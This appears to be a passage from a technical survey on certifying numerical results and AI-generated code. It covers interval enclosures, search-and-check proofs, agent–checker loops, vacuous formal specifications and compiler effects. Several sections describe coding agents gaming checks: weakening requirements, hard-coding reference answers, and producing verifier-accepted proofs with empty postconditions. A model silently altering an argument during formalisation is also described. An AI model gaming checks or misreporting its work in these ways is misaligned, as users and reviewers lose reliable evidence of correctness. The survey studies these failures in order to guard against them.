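The solution of a differential equation is a function, so an enclosure has to consist of two functions, one below it and one above. Suppose du/dt = f(t, u) and u(0) is known. A function v is a valid upper bound if v(0) ≥ u(0) and dv/dt ≥ f(t, v) at all times. The solution then can't cross v from below, because wherever they meet, the slope of v is at least as large as the solution's. A lower bound satisfies the same conditions with the inequalities reversed.

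For du/dt = −u with u(0) = 1, the functions 1 − t and 1 − t + t²/2 pass the test for every t ≥ 0. The slope of the second is −1 + t, for example, and the equation only asks for −1 + t − t²/2. At t = 0.1 the solution must therefore lie between 0.900 and 0.905. (It is 0.9048.)

*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) applies this to physics-informed neural networks, which are trained so that their output satisfies a differential equation at randomly chosen times. Training can settle on a wrong function, and the loss gives no guaranteed error bound. Tanaka and Yatabe first train one network to approximate the solution. They then train two more, whose outputs always lie between 0 and a chosen tolerance ε. Subtracting one output from the approximation gives a candidate lower function, and adding the other gives a candidate upper function.

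Training encourages the inequalities to hold but doesn't guarantee them, so the checker has to prove them. It splits the time range into 100 pieces and, on each piece, uses interval arithmetic to enclose the difference between the candidate's slope and the slope that f prescribes. If the whole enclosure has the right sign, the piece passes. If the whole enclosure has the wrong sign, the checker rejects the candidate. Otherwise, it halves the piece and tries again.

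The first example is the logistic equation for population growth, du/dt = u(1 − u/2), from t = 0 to 10 with u(0) = 0.5. The second lets the growth rate and the capacity vary with time, so its solution has no simple formula to compare with. The table shows how often networks with three to six layers passed the check at the end of training.

| Tolerance ε | Logistic equation | Time-varying version |
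|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| 0.0313 | 99–100% | 100% |
| 0.0156 | 98–100% | 41–99% |
| 0.0078 | 13–25% | Not reported |
| 0.0039 | 0% | Not reported |

The sharp drop in the second column suggests that the approximation's own error is between 0.004 and 0.008. The two stages of training took about 4 to 20 minutes, and the check usually took a few seconds.

In the third example, du/dt = t² + u² with u(0) = 0, the solution becomes infinite shortly after t = 2. Near that time u is too large to approximate well, so the networks learn (2 − t)u instead. The check proves that at t = 1.9375, u is finite and at least 14.893. From then on, u grows at least as fast as the solution of du/dt = u² starting from 14.893, which becomes infinite after a further 1/14.893, or about 0.067. The original solution therefore becomes infinite between t = 1.9375 and t = 2.005.

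These equations are easy, and the enclosures are wide by the standards of numerical analysis. Verified solvers such as Immler's already handle them without a neural network. *Learn and Verify* adds a way to certify a function from a source that offers no guarantee. So far, the method covers only single first-order equations. In a system such as the oscillator that Kellison and Appel verified, one unknown can drive another above its upper function, so the simple comparison fails.

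### Search and check in mathematics

Many mathematics papers of 2026 combine an untrusted numerical search with a rigorous checker. This works best when even a bad search result leads to a true statement. For example, suppose we want a lower bound on x + y, where x and y are not negative, x + 2y ≥ 4 and 3x + y ≥ 6. Multiplying the two conditions by 0.4 and 0.2 and adding them gives x + y ≥ 2.8, which is the best possible bound. An imprecise search might return 0.39 and 0.19 instead, which give 0.96x + 0.97y ≥ 2.7. Because x and y are not negative, it follows that x + y ≥ 2.7, which is weaker but still true.

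Wikström (2026), in *An improved lower bound for Bloch's constant*, certifies a computed answer to a problem with infinitely many conditions. Bloch's constant is the size of the largest disc that the image of every suitably scaled complex function must contain without folding. A floating-point search picks the multipliers, and the ball-arithmetic library Arb recomputes every inequality that follows from them. Wikström writes that all the floating-point computation "is search; none of it is trusted". The paper raises the best earlier lower bound from √3/4 + 0.0003 to √3/4 + 0.0153.

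Other papers cover a region with boxes. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*, ask what share of a market's possible welfare can be achieved when buyers and sellers keep their valuations private. The answer, about 88.8% in the worst case, is the minimum of a function of three parameters. A search divides the parameter region into 167,505 boxes. It labels each box with a reason why the minimum can't be there, except for 1,000 boxes around the minimum, which get a separate analysis. The checker tests every label with interval arithmetic and rejects the whole certificate if any label fails.

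A checker of this kind must not rely on numbers from the search. The one in *An exact hierarchy for Lebesgue's universal covering constant* (2026) recomputes the bound for every box instead of using the bound stored in the file. In *A Proof of the Koumandos--Ruscheweyh Conjecture* (2026), approximate roots are used only to decide where to look, and the checker accepts an interval around a root only after proving that the function has opposite signs at the two ends.

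Certification usually loses some accuracy. In one demonstration from *NeuralCert*, the search returned 1.9967, but rigorous allowances for errors made the certified value about 0.025 lower. The loss can be much smaller. *Chebyshev-Exact Acceleration under Hessian Variation, II* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč, 2026) certified a lower bound of 1.142683 for a constant that is at most 1.142693.

Several of these projects used AI. *The I3322 quantum value is attained spatially but not in finite dimension* (2026), about an inequality in quantum theory, used it most widely.

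| Work | Declared use of AI |
|---|---|
| *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* | One model attempted the argument and another criticised it in fresh conversations |
| Wikström | Brainstorming, auditing proofs, numerical exploration and checking scripts |
| *The I3322 quantum value is attained spatially but not in finite dimension* | Finding proofs, programming, building checks and auditing, with some sessions told to refute the work |
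| Trela | Exploring proofs, and developing and testing the checker |
| Liu and colleagues | Language, exposition and manuscript preparation only |

In three of these cases, AI also helped build the checker, which weakens the argument that only the search is untrusted. Wikström and Trela both say they reviewed the code themselves, which is more realistic for a short checker than for a large search program, but checkers have bugs too. In *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026), the checker exposed a mistake in the search, which had labelled twelve boxes as empty because a loop stopped too early. An audit then found a fault in a checker, which the paper's final results correct. The paper has only one implementation of each checker, whereas Liu and colleagues wrote theirs twice, with different arithmetic libraries.

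### Costs and limits

The user must repeat the check for every answer, because a certificate covers only one answer, whereas a theorem about a program covers every run. Solving n dense linear equations Ax = b by elimination takes about 2n³/3 operations. Computing an approximate inverse B of A and then the product BA takes about 2n³ operations each, so the check can take six times as many operations as the solution. If only b changes, the user can reuse B and ‖I − BA‖, and each new answer needs only about n² operations.

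Large sparse systems, in which most entries of A are zero, are harder. The inverse of a sparse matrix is usually dense, so for a million unknowns B would have 10¹² entries and fill 8 terabytes in double precision. *Method for Verifying Solutions of Sparse Linear Systems with General Coefficients* (2024) avoids B by using the bound ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖b − Ax̂‖. The residual b − Ax̂ is easy to compute, but a guaranteed upper bound on ‖A⁻¹‖ is difficult to obtain. The method derives one from a factorisation of a related matrix and a bound on that factorisation's error.

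Ill-conditioned problems may yield no bound. In double precision, rounding errors in B alone push ‖I − BA‖ towards 1 as the condition number approaches 10¹⁶, which is roughly where INTLAB's standard solver stops working. The program then has to report failure or switch to a slower method, such as the one INTLAB provides. On 20 equations with a condition number of 5.5 × 10²⁷, Matlab's ordinary solver printed a warning and returned 73,211 for the first unknown. INTLAB's slower method proved that the value is about 93,166 and enclosed all 20 unknowns to within a relative error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Double roots cause a similar difficulty for nonlinear equations. At b = 2 the slope of x² + bx + 1 is zero at the root, so the interval Newton test cannot confirm the root, however narrow the starting interval.

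The checker also takes the equations as given. If they come from replacing derivatives with finite steps, the certificate doesn't cover the discretisation error. Storing the equations can also change them. INTLAB's demonstration includes ten equations with coefficients 1/(i + j − 1) and every right-hand side equal to 1. With exact fractions, the first unknown is −10, but INTLAB's guaranteed enclosure is a narrow interval around −9.9983 that does not contain −10. The enclosure is correct for the matrix in memory, but Matlab had already rounded fractions such as 1/3 and 1/5 to doubles.

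## Building the checks into code generation, and what they cost in freedom

When a checker rejects an answer, the user is left without one, but if a coding agent wrote the program, the agent can read the rejection and try again. Checks that run during generation also influence what the agent writes, because only code that the checker can analyze passes.

### The loop, and what a failure report should contain

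The agent writes a program, a checker examines it, and the agent uses the checker's report to revise it. This repeats until the program passes or the budget runs out.

The more wrong programs an agent submits, the more likely an unsound check is to accept one. Suppose a set of tests accepts one wrong program in a hundred. If an agent submits a hundred wrong programs, each with an independent chance of being accepted, the probability that at least one is accepted is 63%. A sound check accepts none of them, so failed attempts waste only time. This holds only if the agent can't edit the requirement or the checker.

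*CodeGrad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the checker. This critic reviews the program, and the model that wrote the program must supply a prose "proof" that it is correct. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the success rate rose from 69.5% to 88.4%. This is a reasonable way to get better code, but a model's prose argument about its own program is not a certificate of correctness. The critic can also mislead. On harder competition problems, the success rate fell from 25.1% to 20.1% when the critic could run code as well as read it.

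A check that returns only "fail" gives the agent little help in fixing its code. Suppose the agent submits the textbook formula for the smaller root of x² + bx + 1 = 0, and the relative error must be at most 4u for b from 10 to 10¹⁵⁰. A test can report a failing input, such as b = 10⁸, where the error is 25%. An interval run can show which step loses the accuracy. The enclosure's relative width is about 10⁻¹⁶ before the program subtracts b and 67% afterwards, so the agent knows which line to rewrite. A proof assistant reports the goal it could not prove. If the agent has switched to the better formula but left out the upper limit on b, the unproved goal is that b² stays below 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. No further algebra can prove that from b ≥ 10 alone, so the agent needs to add a range check.

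Of these reports, only the failing input proves that the code is wrong. For b from 3 to 100, for example, plain intervals are far too wide for the textbook formula, even though the formula is accurate there. An agent that mistakes this for an error will rewrite good code, so the report should distinguish "refuted" from "not proved". In *Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each check returns the rule it tested, the input it used, the size of the discrepancy and a status. The status can be "unavailable", so that a check that could not run does not count as a pass.

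A report can also contain too much information. If it includes the right answer, the agent can copy that answer into a special case in the code. Ning and colleagues keep the reference values inside the checker and use a separate grader with hidden tests to determine whether the final program is right.

### How much ready-made checks helped

Ning and colleagues tested whether agents repair scientific code better with executable checks than with the same rules in writing. In September 2026 they had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents repair programs that had failed problems from SciCode, a benchmark of numerical tasks from research. Every agent received written rules that named a function, a test input, a relation the output must satisfy and a tolerance. One rule required a quantum-mechanical wave function to satisfy the discretised equation to a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on three grids. One group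 of agents could also call a command that ran these checks on the current program. Agents in the other group could write the checks themselves in Python. Both groups had the same limits on responses, revisions and computing time, and each tried every task twice.

| Tasks | Repaired with written rules | Repaired with rules and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 SciCode tasks | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 7 further SciCode tasks | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
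| 12 SciCode tasks from an earlier experiment | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 SciCode tasks with other faulty starting programs | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 12 differential equation tasks | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The first two rows together give 26 of 30 against 29 of 30, which is weak evidence that the checks help. Results tied on eleven of the fifteen tasks, the checks did better on three, and the written rules did better on one. If the checks made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5% of the time. In the first row, the whole difference comes from one molecular dynamics task. The fourth row shows a larger gain, but the researchers had developed their checks on the same five tasks.

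The checks were also poor at finding faults. All fifteen starting programs in the first two rows were wrong, but the checks flagged only three. The molecular dynamics program passed all five of its checks, and the agents that repaired it used ordinary Python to find its mistakes in the treatment of boundaries and pressure. It is unclear what, if anything, the ready-made checks contributed to that repair.

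Choosing the right relation matters more than having many. To test one checker, the researchers deliberately transposed a rotation. The faulty version still passed checks on the identity, the inverse and the length of vectors, and only a check that rebuilt a whole field after the rotation caught the error.

Across the fifteen tasks, the agents with checks wrote at least 4.9% less output but used 87% more processor time to run code. On the differential equations, they wrote 31% less output. The largest added burden may well be the time people spent writing the checks, which nobody recorded.

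### What each guarantee forbids

These checks test the code on a few sampled inputs, so they place almost no restriction on how it is written. A sound checker has to analyze everything the program does, and it rejects any code it can't analyze.

| Guarantee | Code it forbids or discourages | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit equality with a reference | Reordered sums and fast approximate functions | 8 of 30 selected kernels left without a full proof |
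| Equality over the real numbers (VOLTA) | Branches and memory addresses that depend on the data, array sizes that are not fixed | Under a minute for each of four AI-written kernels |
| Grade A bound on matrix products | Strassen-like methods | About n³ operations instead of n²·⁸¹ |
| Static bound on rounding error | Loops that run until values settle, functions that jump between branches, library functions with no known error limit | Usually seconds, but 28 minutes for HOL Light to confirm one bound |
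| Enclosure from an interval run | Algorithms whose intervals widen at each step, compiler options that change rounding | GPU kernels 2.7 times slower |
| Theorem in a proof assistant | Little in principle, but someone must find the proof | Two to three months to formalise selected results from a textbook |
| Certificate for one answer | Nothing in the solver | Up to six times the work of a dense linear solve |

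Speed is usually the more serious loss. A rule against reordering sums removes much of the reason to write a fast GPU kernel. Three levels of Strassen's recursion save about a third of the multiplications but require extra additions. A user who demands grade A gives up that saving. The agent could keep most of it under grade B. Demmel and colleagues note that rescaling the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other raises Strassen's method from grade C to grade B with only about n² extra operations.

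Restrictions on the programming language are less of a problem, because an agent can easily rewrite a program in a plainer style. Browne and colleagues accept a translator that covers only part of CUDA because it is small enough to inspect. Agents also managed with LARK's predefined operations. Zhang and colleagues report that the model GLM 5.3 got 10 of 12 simpler benchmark kernels through, and that Claude Opus 5.5 got all five harder ones through.

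### Fixing the arithmetic and generating the rest

Much of a simulation code only allocates arrays, exchanges data between processors or copies blocks to a GPU. An agent could write those parts freely if the arithmetic stayed fixed.

Aschmann, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Application-Defined Abstractions to Separate Numerical Intent from Computation Orchestration*, tried this on Spark, a solver for compressible gas flow in the simulation system Flash-X. A language model first wrote out every arithmetic step of the solver in mathematical notation. The researchers, with more help from models, used this to build a core of 1,102 lines that never refers to an array directly. For example, the core uses a symbol for the density in a grid cell. A deterministic program then replaces the symbol with U(DENS,i,j,k) or U(i,j,k,DENS), depending on how the surrounding model-generated code stores its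 data.

The new version closely matched the original. After 100 steps of a smooth vortex, no value differed by more than 1.9 × 10⁻¹². After a full period, the largest difference was 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.006% of the solver's largest error. Connecting the core to an independently written grid took 255 lines of code, and running it on a GPU took 732, both without changing the core. The GPU and the CPU returned identical bits on all five test problems once the researchers stopped the compiler from merging multiplications and additions.

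The separation did not measurably slow the code, which took 0.127 seconds per step against 0.140 for the original. It also allowed optimisation. Sending 64 blocks to the GPU at a time instead of one reduced the time per step from 358 to 30 milliseconds, with results identical to the last bit.

Aschmann and colleagues proved nothing about the core, which users trust because Spark has a long record. A fixed core would at least give a prover a stable target, since an agent could rewrite the surroundings without touching a single proved line. The target is still large, at about fifty times the length of the C program that Kellison and Appel verified. The surrounding code can also change the numbers. It controls the time steps, for example, and leaving out Flash-X's short first step changed the vortex by up to 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than the solver's largest error of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. (Some of that may only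 mean that the run ended at a slightly different time.)

### Proving what one can and labelling it

In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) leave the code mostly unrestricted and prove whatever their tools can. They prompt GPT-5.1 to turn a description into a C program that is easy to verify, for instance by avoiding recursion, and to add assertions about what should be true at particular lines. Bounded model checkers then examine every possible run in which each loop repeats at most five times. If they can't prove an assertion by itself, they try again assuming that the earlier assertions hold. The user receives the program with a comment for each proved assertion, which states the loop limit and any assumptions. Unproved assertions don't appear.

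For 17 programs, the checkers proved 474 of 514 assertions outright and five more conditionally. Fourteen of the remaining 35 came from one program, where a checker's approximation of some operators produced false counterexamples. The time per program ranged from 2.4 seconds to 35 minutes. Two of the tasks were numerical. Checking all 17 assertions about Gaussian elimination took 140 seconds, and checking all 21 about the simplex method, which tests whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, took 163 seconds.

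These facts are proved only for a smaller version of the program, in which the model has lowered the limits so that no loop exceeds five passes. A fact about Gaussian elimination therefore covers perhaps five equations, while the user may want to solve a thousand. The model also chooses the assertions, and it does not have to choose one about accuracy. It could assert that the pivot is not zero, which can be true even when the program's answer has no correct digits.

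Wu and colleagues tested the labels on crowdworkers, who answered eight of ten questions about the programs more accurately when the comments were present. This is not surprising, since each question was about something stated in a comment. They warn that partial facts may lead users to believe the whole program is correct. For the quadratic, a safer label would also give the limits of the proof, which guarantees a relative error below 4u for b from 10 to 10¹⁵⁰ and nothing outside that range.

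### Having the user confirm the requirement

An agent that is free to change the code should not also be free to change the requirement, because it could weaken the requirement until it no longer matched what the user needed.

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, add a step to prevent this kind of mismatch. Their system, Astrogator, uses a formal language that reads almost like English. The user confirms that a statement in this language expresses the request, and a verifier checks the generated code against the statement, so the user never has to read the code. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved code correct in 83% of the cases where it was correct and identified incorrect code in 92%.

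The tasks were in Ansible, a language for configuring computers, so the figures don't cover rounding. Ansible also makes verification easier. Councilman and colleagues point out that many specialised languages are less powerful than general-purpose ones, which can make their programs easier to verify. They doubt that their way of checking Ansible will work for all languages.

According to the Astrogator paper, even a formal statement that the user has confirmed usually permits more programs than the user would accept, because people leave things out. "Create a file" omits the owner and the contents. "Compute the smaller root" omits the range of b, the tolerance and the treatment of NaN. A numerical version of Astrogator would have to prompt the user for these details, which a scientist could supply in a minute without knowing any numerical analysis.

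### Checking at run time and falling back

A program can also use a fast method that nobody has proved accurate on every input, as long as it detects the inputs on which the method might fail and sends them to a trusted routine. The guarantee then depends on the detector and the trusted routine.

The fourth-ranked entry in the QR competition had such a fallback, but it failed on three inputs that it handled with its fast methods instead. Fountoulakis and colleagues conclude that a kernel must meet its accuracy requirement on every code path. Checking the finished factors would have caught all three failures, but forming QᵀA and QᵀQ takes about 4n³ operations, compared with about 8n³/3 for a Householder factorisation that also produces Q. Matrix multiplication runs much faster per operation than factorisation on a GPU, but the check would still cancel part of the speedup.

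The method in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) inspects the input instead. It is part of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and multiplies double-precision matrices on hardware built for 8-bit integers. It cuts each number into 8-bit slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results. The slices have no exponents of their own, so a number much smaller than its neighbours needs extra slices to keep its digits.

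For one dot product of x and y, the number of extra bits is

(largest exponent in x) + (largest exponent in y) − (largest exponent among the products xᵢyᵢ),

plus one for safety. Take x = (2⁴⁰, 1) and y = (1, 2⁴⁰). Both products are 2⁴⁰, so the formula gives 40 + 40 − 40 = 40, and with the safety bit the method needs 53 + 41 = 94 bits. If y is (2⁴⁰, 1) instead, the products are 2⁸⁰ and 1. The small entries hardly matter, and 54 bits are enough. The work grows with the square of the number of slices, so 94 bits, or twelve slices, cost about three times as much as 54 bits, which fit in seven.

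With this many bits, storing the entries changes each product by at most a few u times the largest product. The largest product is one of the terms in |x|·|y|, so the n errors add up to at most a small multiple of nu|x|·|y|. This is the grade A bound, as long as nothing overflows or underflows.

Finding the largest product for every pair of a row and a column would take too long, so the program divides the vectors into blocks. In each block, it adds the largest exponent from one vector to the smallest from the other. This sum never exceeds the exponent of a real product, because the entry with the largest exponent is multiplied by an entry in the same block whose exponent is at least the smallest one there. The program may therefore overestimate the number of bits needed, but it will never underestimate it.

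If the matrices contain an infinity or a NaN, or need so many slices that emulation would be slower, the program runs ordinary double-precision multiplication. The checks took less than 10% of the running time. Even with the checks, emulated multiplication was up to 2.3 times as fast as the ordinary routine on one NVIDIA GPU and up to 13.2 times as fast on another. A QR factorisation that used it ran up to 3.7 times as fast, with residuals that matched ordinary double precision at every size. With a fixed 55 bits and no checks, the residuals slowly worsened as the matrices got larger.

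The guarantee has gaps. The method treats −0 as +0, and when an intermediate result overflows, it produces infinities and NaNs in fewer cases than ordinary arithmetic does. An accuracy requirement that depends on those values would fail. The safety proof is on paper, and no proof assistant has checked it. Demmel and colleagues left tests of the range estimate to future work.

### Choosing a method

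The choice depends largely on how often the code will run. A theorem is worth proving for a routine that runs a million times, while a certificate takes less work for a calculation that someone needs once. For a whole simulation, the table lists a combination of methods.

| Situation | Method | What the agent must avoid | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula with a known input range | Let the agent or Herbie rewrite it freely, then bound the error with a static tool such as FPTaylor | Library functions with no known error limit | Split the range, or rewrite the operations that contribute most to the bound |
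| Long loop | Bound the error of one pass and extend it by induction in a proof assistant, or use a verified solver that encloses the result | Updates for which nobody can state an invariant | Look for a missing range or a stronger invariant |
| Linear solve | Accept any solver and certify each answer | Nothing | Solve again in higher precision |
| GPU replacement for a reference | For functions of single elements, prove bit-for-bit equality. For long sums, prove equality over the reals and bound the rounding error of both programs | Fast approximate functions in the first case, memory addresses that depend on the data in the second | Run the reference |
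| Whole simulation | Fix the arithmetic core, check the discretisation symbolically, prove bounds for single steps where possible and label the rest | Changes to the arithmetic core | Return to the last accepted version and list what remains unproved |

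## What a certificate leaves unproved

Even with a certificate, the function that computes the smaller root can return a wrong number if the requirement was too weak, or if the compiler or processor does something the proof didn't allow for. It makes sense to look at the requirement first, because if it is empty, the certificate guarantees nothing about the number.

### Empty and weak requirements

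*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) measures how much AI-written proofs establish. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: the verifier rejects the proof, the verifier accepts a proof that never refers to the specification, or the specification misses what the user wanted.

They worked with Dafny, a language in which programmers write statements about a function's result, called postconditions, for a verifier to prove. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they rebuilt a system that other researchers had published in 2025 and ran it ten times on each task in three sets of short programming tasks. The last two rows of the table show shares of the accepted programs.

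| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Postcondition that uses the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The example in the system's prompt probably explains most of this. It has a function without a postcondition and a main program that lists expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. For most programs, the verifier had therefore proved little more than that the code terminates and performs no illegal operation. Although 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed their tests, the certificates weren't evidence that the code was correct.

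The 1.9% may be slightly too low. The check only looks for a name from the specification, so it rejects a useful condition written out in full and accepts a named condition that is always true. The 5.3% is harder to dispute, because a program without any postcondition has no proved result.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. Of the 1,080 fully verified programs it produced for one set of Rust problems, 11.5% failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of the 1,545 it produced for another. Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, but a weak specification can easily let a wrong program pass verification. In one of their examples, the function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for the list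 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

A requirement can also be empty because no input satisfies its assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases, and Lean can prove it.

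Lean's default values can also make a proof misleading. Its main library defines the square root of a negative real number as 0, so someone could prove that (−b + √(b² − 4))/2, the formula for a root of x² + bx + 1, lies between −1 and 0 for every b ≥ 0. At b = 1 the formula gives −1/2, which satisfies the theorem, but x² + x + 1 has no real roots.

Two quick tests catch many of these problems. One is to find a realistic input that satisfies every assumption. The other is to check that the requirement rejects a wrong answer. A requirement that the smaller root lie between −1 and 0 fails the second test, because it accepts the textbook formula's wrong answer at b = 10⁸. Vempaty and colleagues automated the second test by turning each postcondition into a program and running it on right and wrong outputs. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and had passed their tests, only 535 also passed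 this check and three related ones. *VerusEval* (2026) includes a similar search for trivial conditions in its evaluation of 13,716 machine-written results for Rust tasks.

### When the theorem and the text differ

Most users will read an explanation of a theorem, in a paper or a model's summary, instead of the theorem itself. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the two can differ even when the formal proof is correct. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked it to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

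The main example from Bastounis and colleagues is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because the formal proof sums a different series. They argue that Lean hasn't checked the written argument, though they accept that it establishes the main theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

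For numerical code, a mismatch between a paper and its formal proof matters most when someone takes a constant from the paper. If the paper gives an error bound of 3u and the Lean theorem proves 4u, the theorem does not cover a program that relies on 3u. The mismatch doesn't matter if the user takes the bound directly from the Lean theorem.

One remedy is to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and compare the result with the original. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case where this worked. ChatGPT drafted a proof, and Aristotle, an automated prover, formalised it before the researchers noticed a gap in the draft. When they translated the Lean version back, they found that Aristotle had silently repaired the gap, and they put the repair in their paper. Bastounis and colleagues object that a back-translation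 can also be unfaithful, so somebody has to check it. That's true, but back-translation is still a good way to find differences.

It is usually easier to review the statements and leave the proofs to Lean. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a formalisation of about 26,000 lines that shows each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper and labels those the paper leaves implicit. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) instructs a language model to compare the Lean statement and the paper in both directions, since an extra assumption in Lean weakens the theorem and a missing conclusion leaves part of the paper unproved. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) prints its five main theorems as Lean source, separately from the proofs, and supplies a script to check that the statements haven't changed.

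It also matters who reviews the formal statements. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and found no accurately formalised statements. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models missed a quarter of the faults in machine-written specifications. VSCL, the agent-written library of numerical analysis, also relies on agents to review its statements, though its procedure is more elaborate. Anyone who depends on one of its bounds should read that bound's formal statement, which is far shorter than the proof.

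Writing a statement formally also exposes assumptions that prose can hide. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a sixty-page argument in number theory that depended on an unproved hypothesis. Lean accepted the theorem only once that hypothesis was written into it. VSCL's error bounds likewise include the explicit condition that no overflow occurs.

### What the compiler may change

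Even a theorem that accurately describes the source code may not describe the program that runs, because a compiler can change the arithmetic. For example, the sum x·x + y + z is exactly 2 when x = 100,000,001, y = −10,000,000,200,000,000 and z = 1, and double precision represents all three inputs exactly.

| What the compiler does | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the source and rounds every operation | x·x loses its last digit and cancels y, then 1 is added | 1 |
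| Uses a fused multiply-add | x·x + y is computed exactly as 1, then 1 is added | 2 |
| Adds y and z first | The 1 disappears when y + z is rounded, and x·x cancels the rest | 0 |

Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds only once, and some compilers use it by default. The usual C compilers change the order of additions in floating-point sums, which is called reassociation, only when an option such as `-ffast-math` allows it.

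Besides reordering sums, that option lets the compiler assume that NaNs and infinities never occur, so the compiler may delete the tests meant to handle them. It can also break FastTwoSum, because the correction b − (sum − a) is always zero in real arithmetic, and a compiler that simplifies it by those rules may replace it with zero.

Some guarantees still hold when a compiler fuses a multiply and an add or reorders a sum. In the standard model, a fused multiply-add is the case where the product's rounding error is zero, so a bound that allows any errors up to the unit roundoff u still holds. The dot-product bound holds for any order of addition. Guarantees of bit-for-bit equality no longer hold, and neither do proofs about routines like FastTwoSum. A certificate should therefore name the compiler and its options, or state which changes the proof allows.

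In practice, different compilers often produce different numerical results from the same program. Wang and Rubio-González (2025), in *LLM-Based Program Generation for Triggering Numerical Inconsistencies Across Compilers*, had GPT-4.1-mini write C programs to expose such differences. Their tool, LLM4FP, gives the model either a grammar for typical numerical code or, about half the time, a program that has already exposed a difference, with a request for a new version. They compiled each program with two ordinary compilers, gcc and clang, and with NVIDIA's GPU compiler, nvcc, at six optimisation settings. The 1,000 programs gave 18,000 comparisons between pairs of compilers, and even a one-bit difference in output counted.

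| Source of the programs | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Varity, an older tool that writes random programs | 2,147 | 11.93% |
| Model with a plain request | 2,417 | 13.43% |
| Model with the grammar | 2,844 | 15.80% |
| LLM4FP | 4,781 | 26.56% |

Both results were ordinary nonzero numbers in over 92% of LLM4FP's disagreements, so nothing would have alerted a user. Most of Varity's disagreements involved infinities or NaNs.

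With optimisation and fused operations turned off, LLM4FP's programs still produced 657 disagreements in 3,000 comparisons, down from 1,081 under fast-math. One likely reason for the remaining disagreements is that the GPU programs used a different library for functions such as sine.

LLM4FP searches for disagreements, so its 26.56% rate should not be applied to ordinary code. The plain request is closer to ordinary use, but the model was still writing test programs. Wang and Rubio-González also caution that not every disagreement is a bug, because compilers are allowed some freedom, and that some programs may contain undefined behaviour, for which the C standard sets no rules.

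### Proofs about the compiled program

Users don't have to trust the compiler if the theorem is proved about the compiled program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run code on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq to prove them. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

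This also reduces the risk of an empty requirement, because the specifications came from tests already in use. But the properties do not cover accuracy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists them as normal exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes. The textbook quadratic formula would satisfy all of them at b = 10⁸. In principle, a numerical analyst could add an assertion that the residual is small, and the same approach would then have to prove something about accuracy. That proof would also require a formal description of the processor's floating-point instructions and would probably be much harder.

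The proofs also concern a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, which few scientific computing centres use. Most use x86 processors, often with GPUs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the developers believe is the first published proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, including its standard C library.

Numerical analysts are also starting to work below the level of source code. A project led by Tekriwal at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory will translate scientific programs into LLVM, an intermediate language shared by many compilers, and prove stability and floating-point correctness there. This would let one set of tools handle several programming languages, but the proofs would not cover the last stages of compilation, which come after LLVM.

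### Hardware that rounds differently

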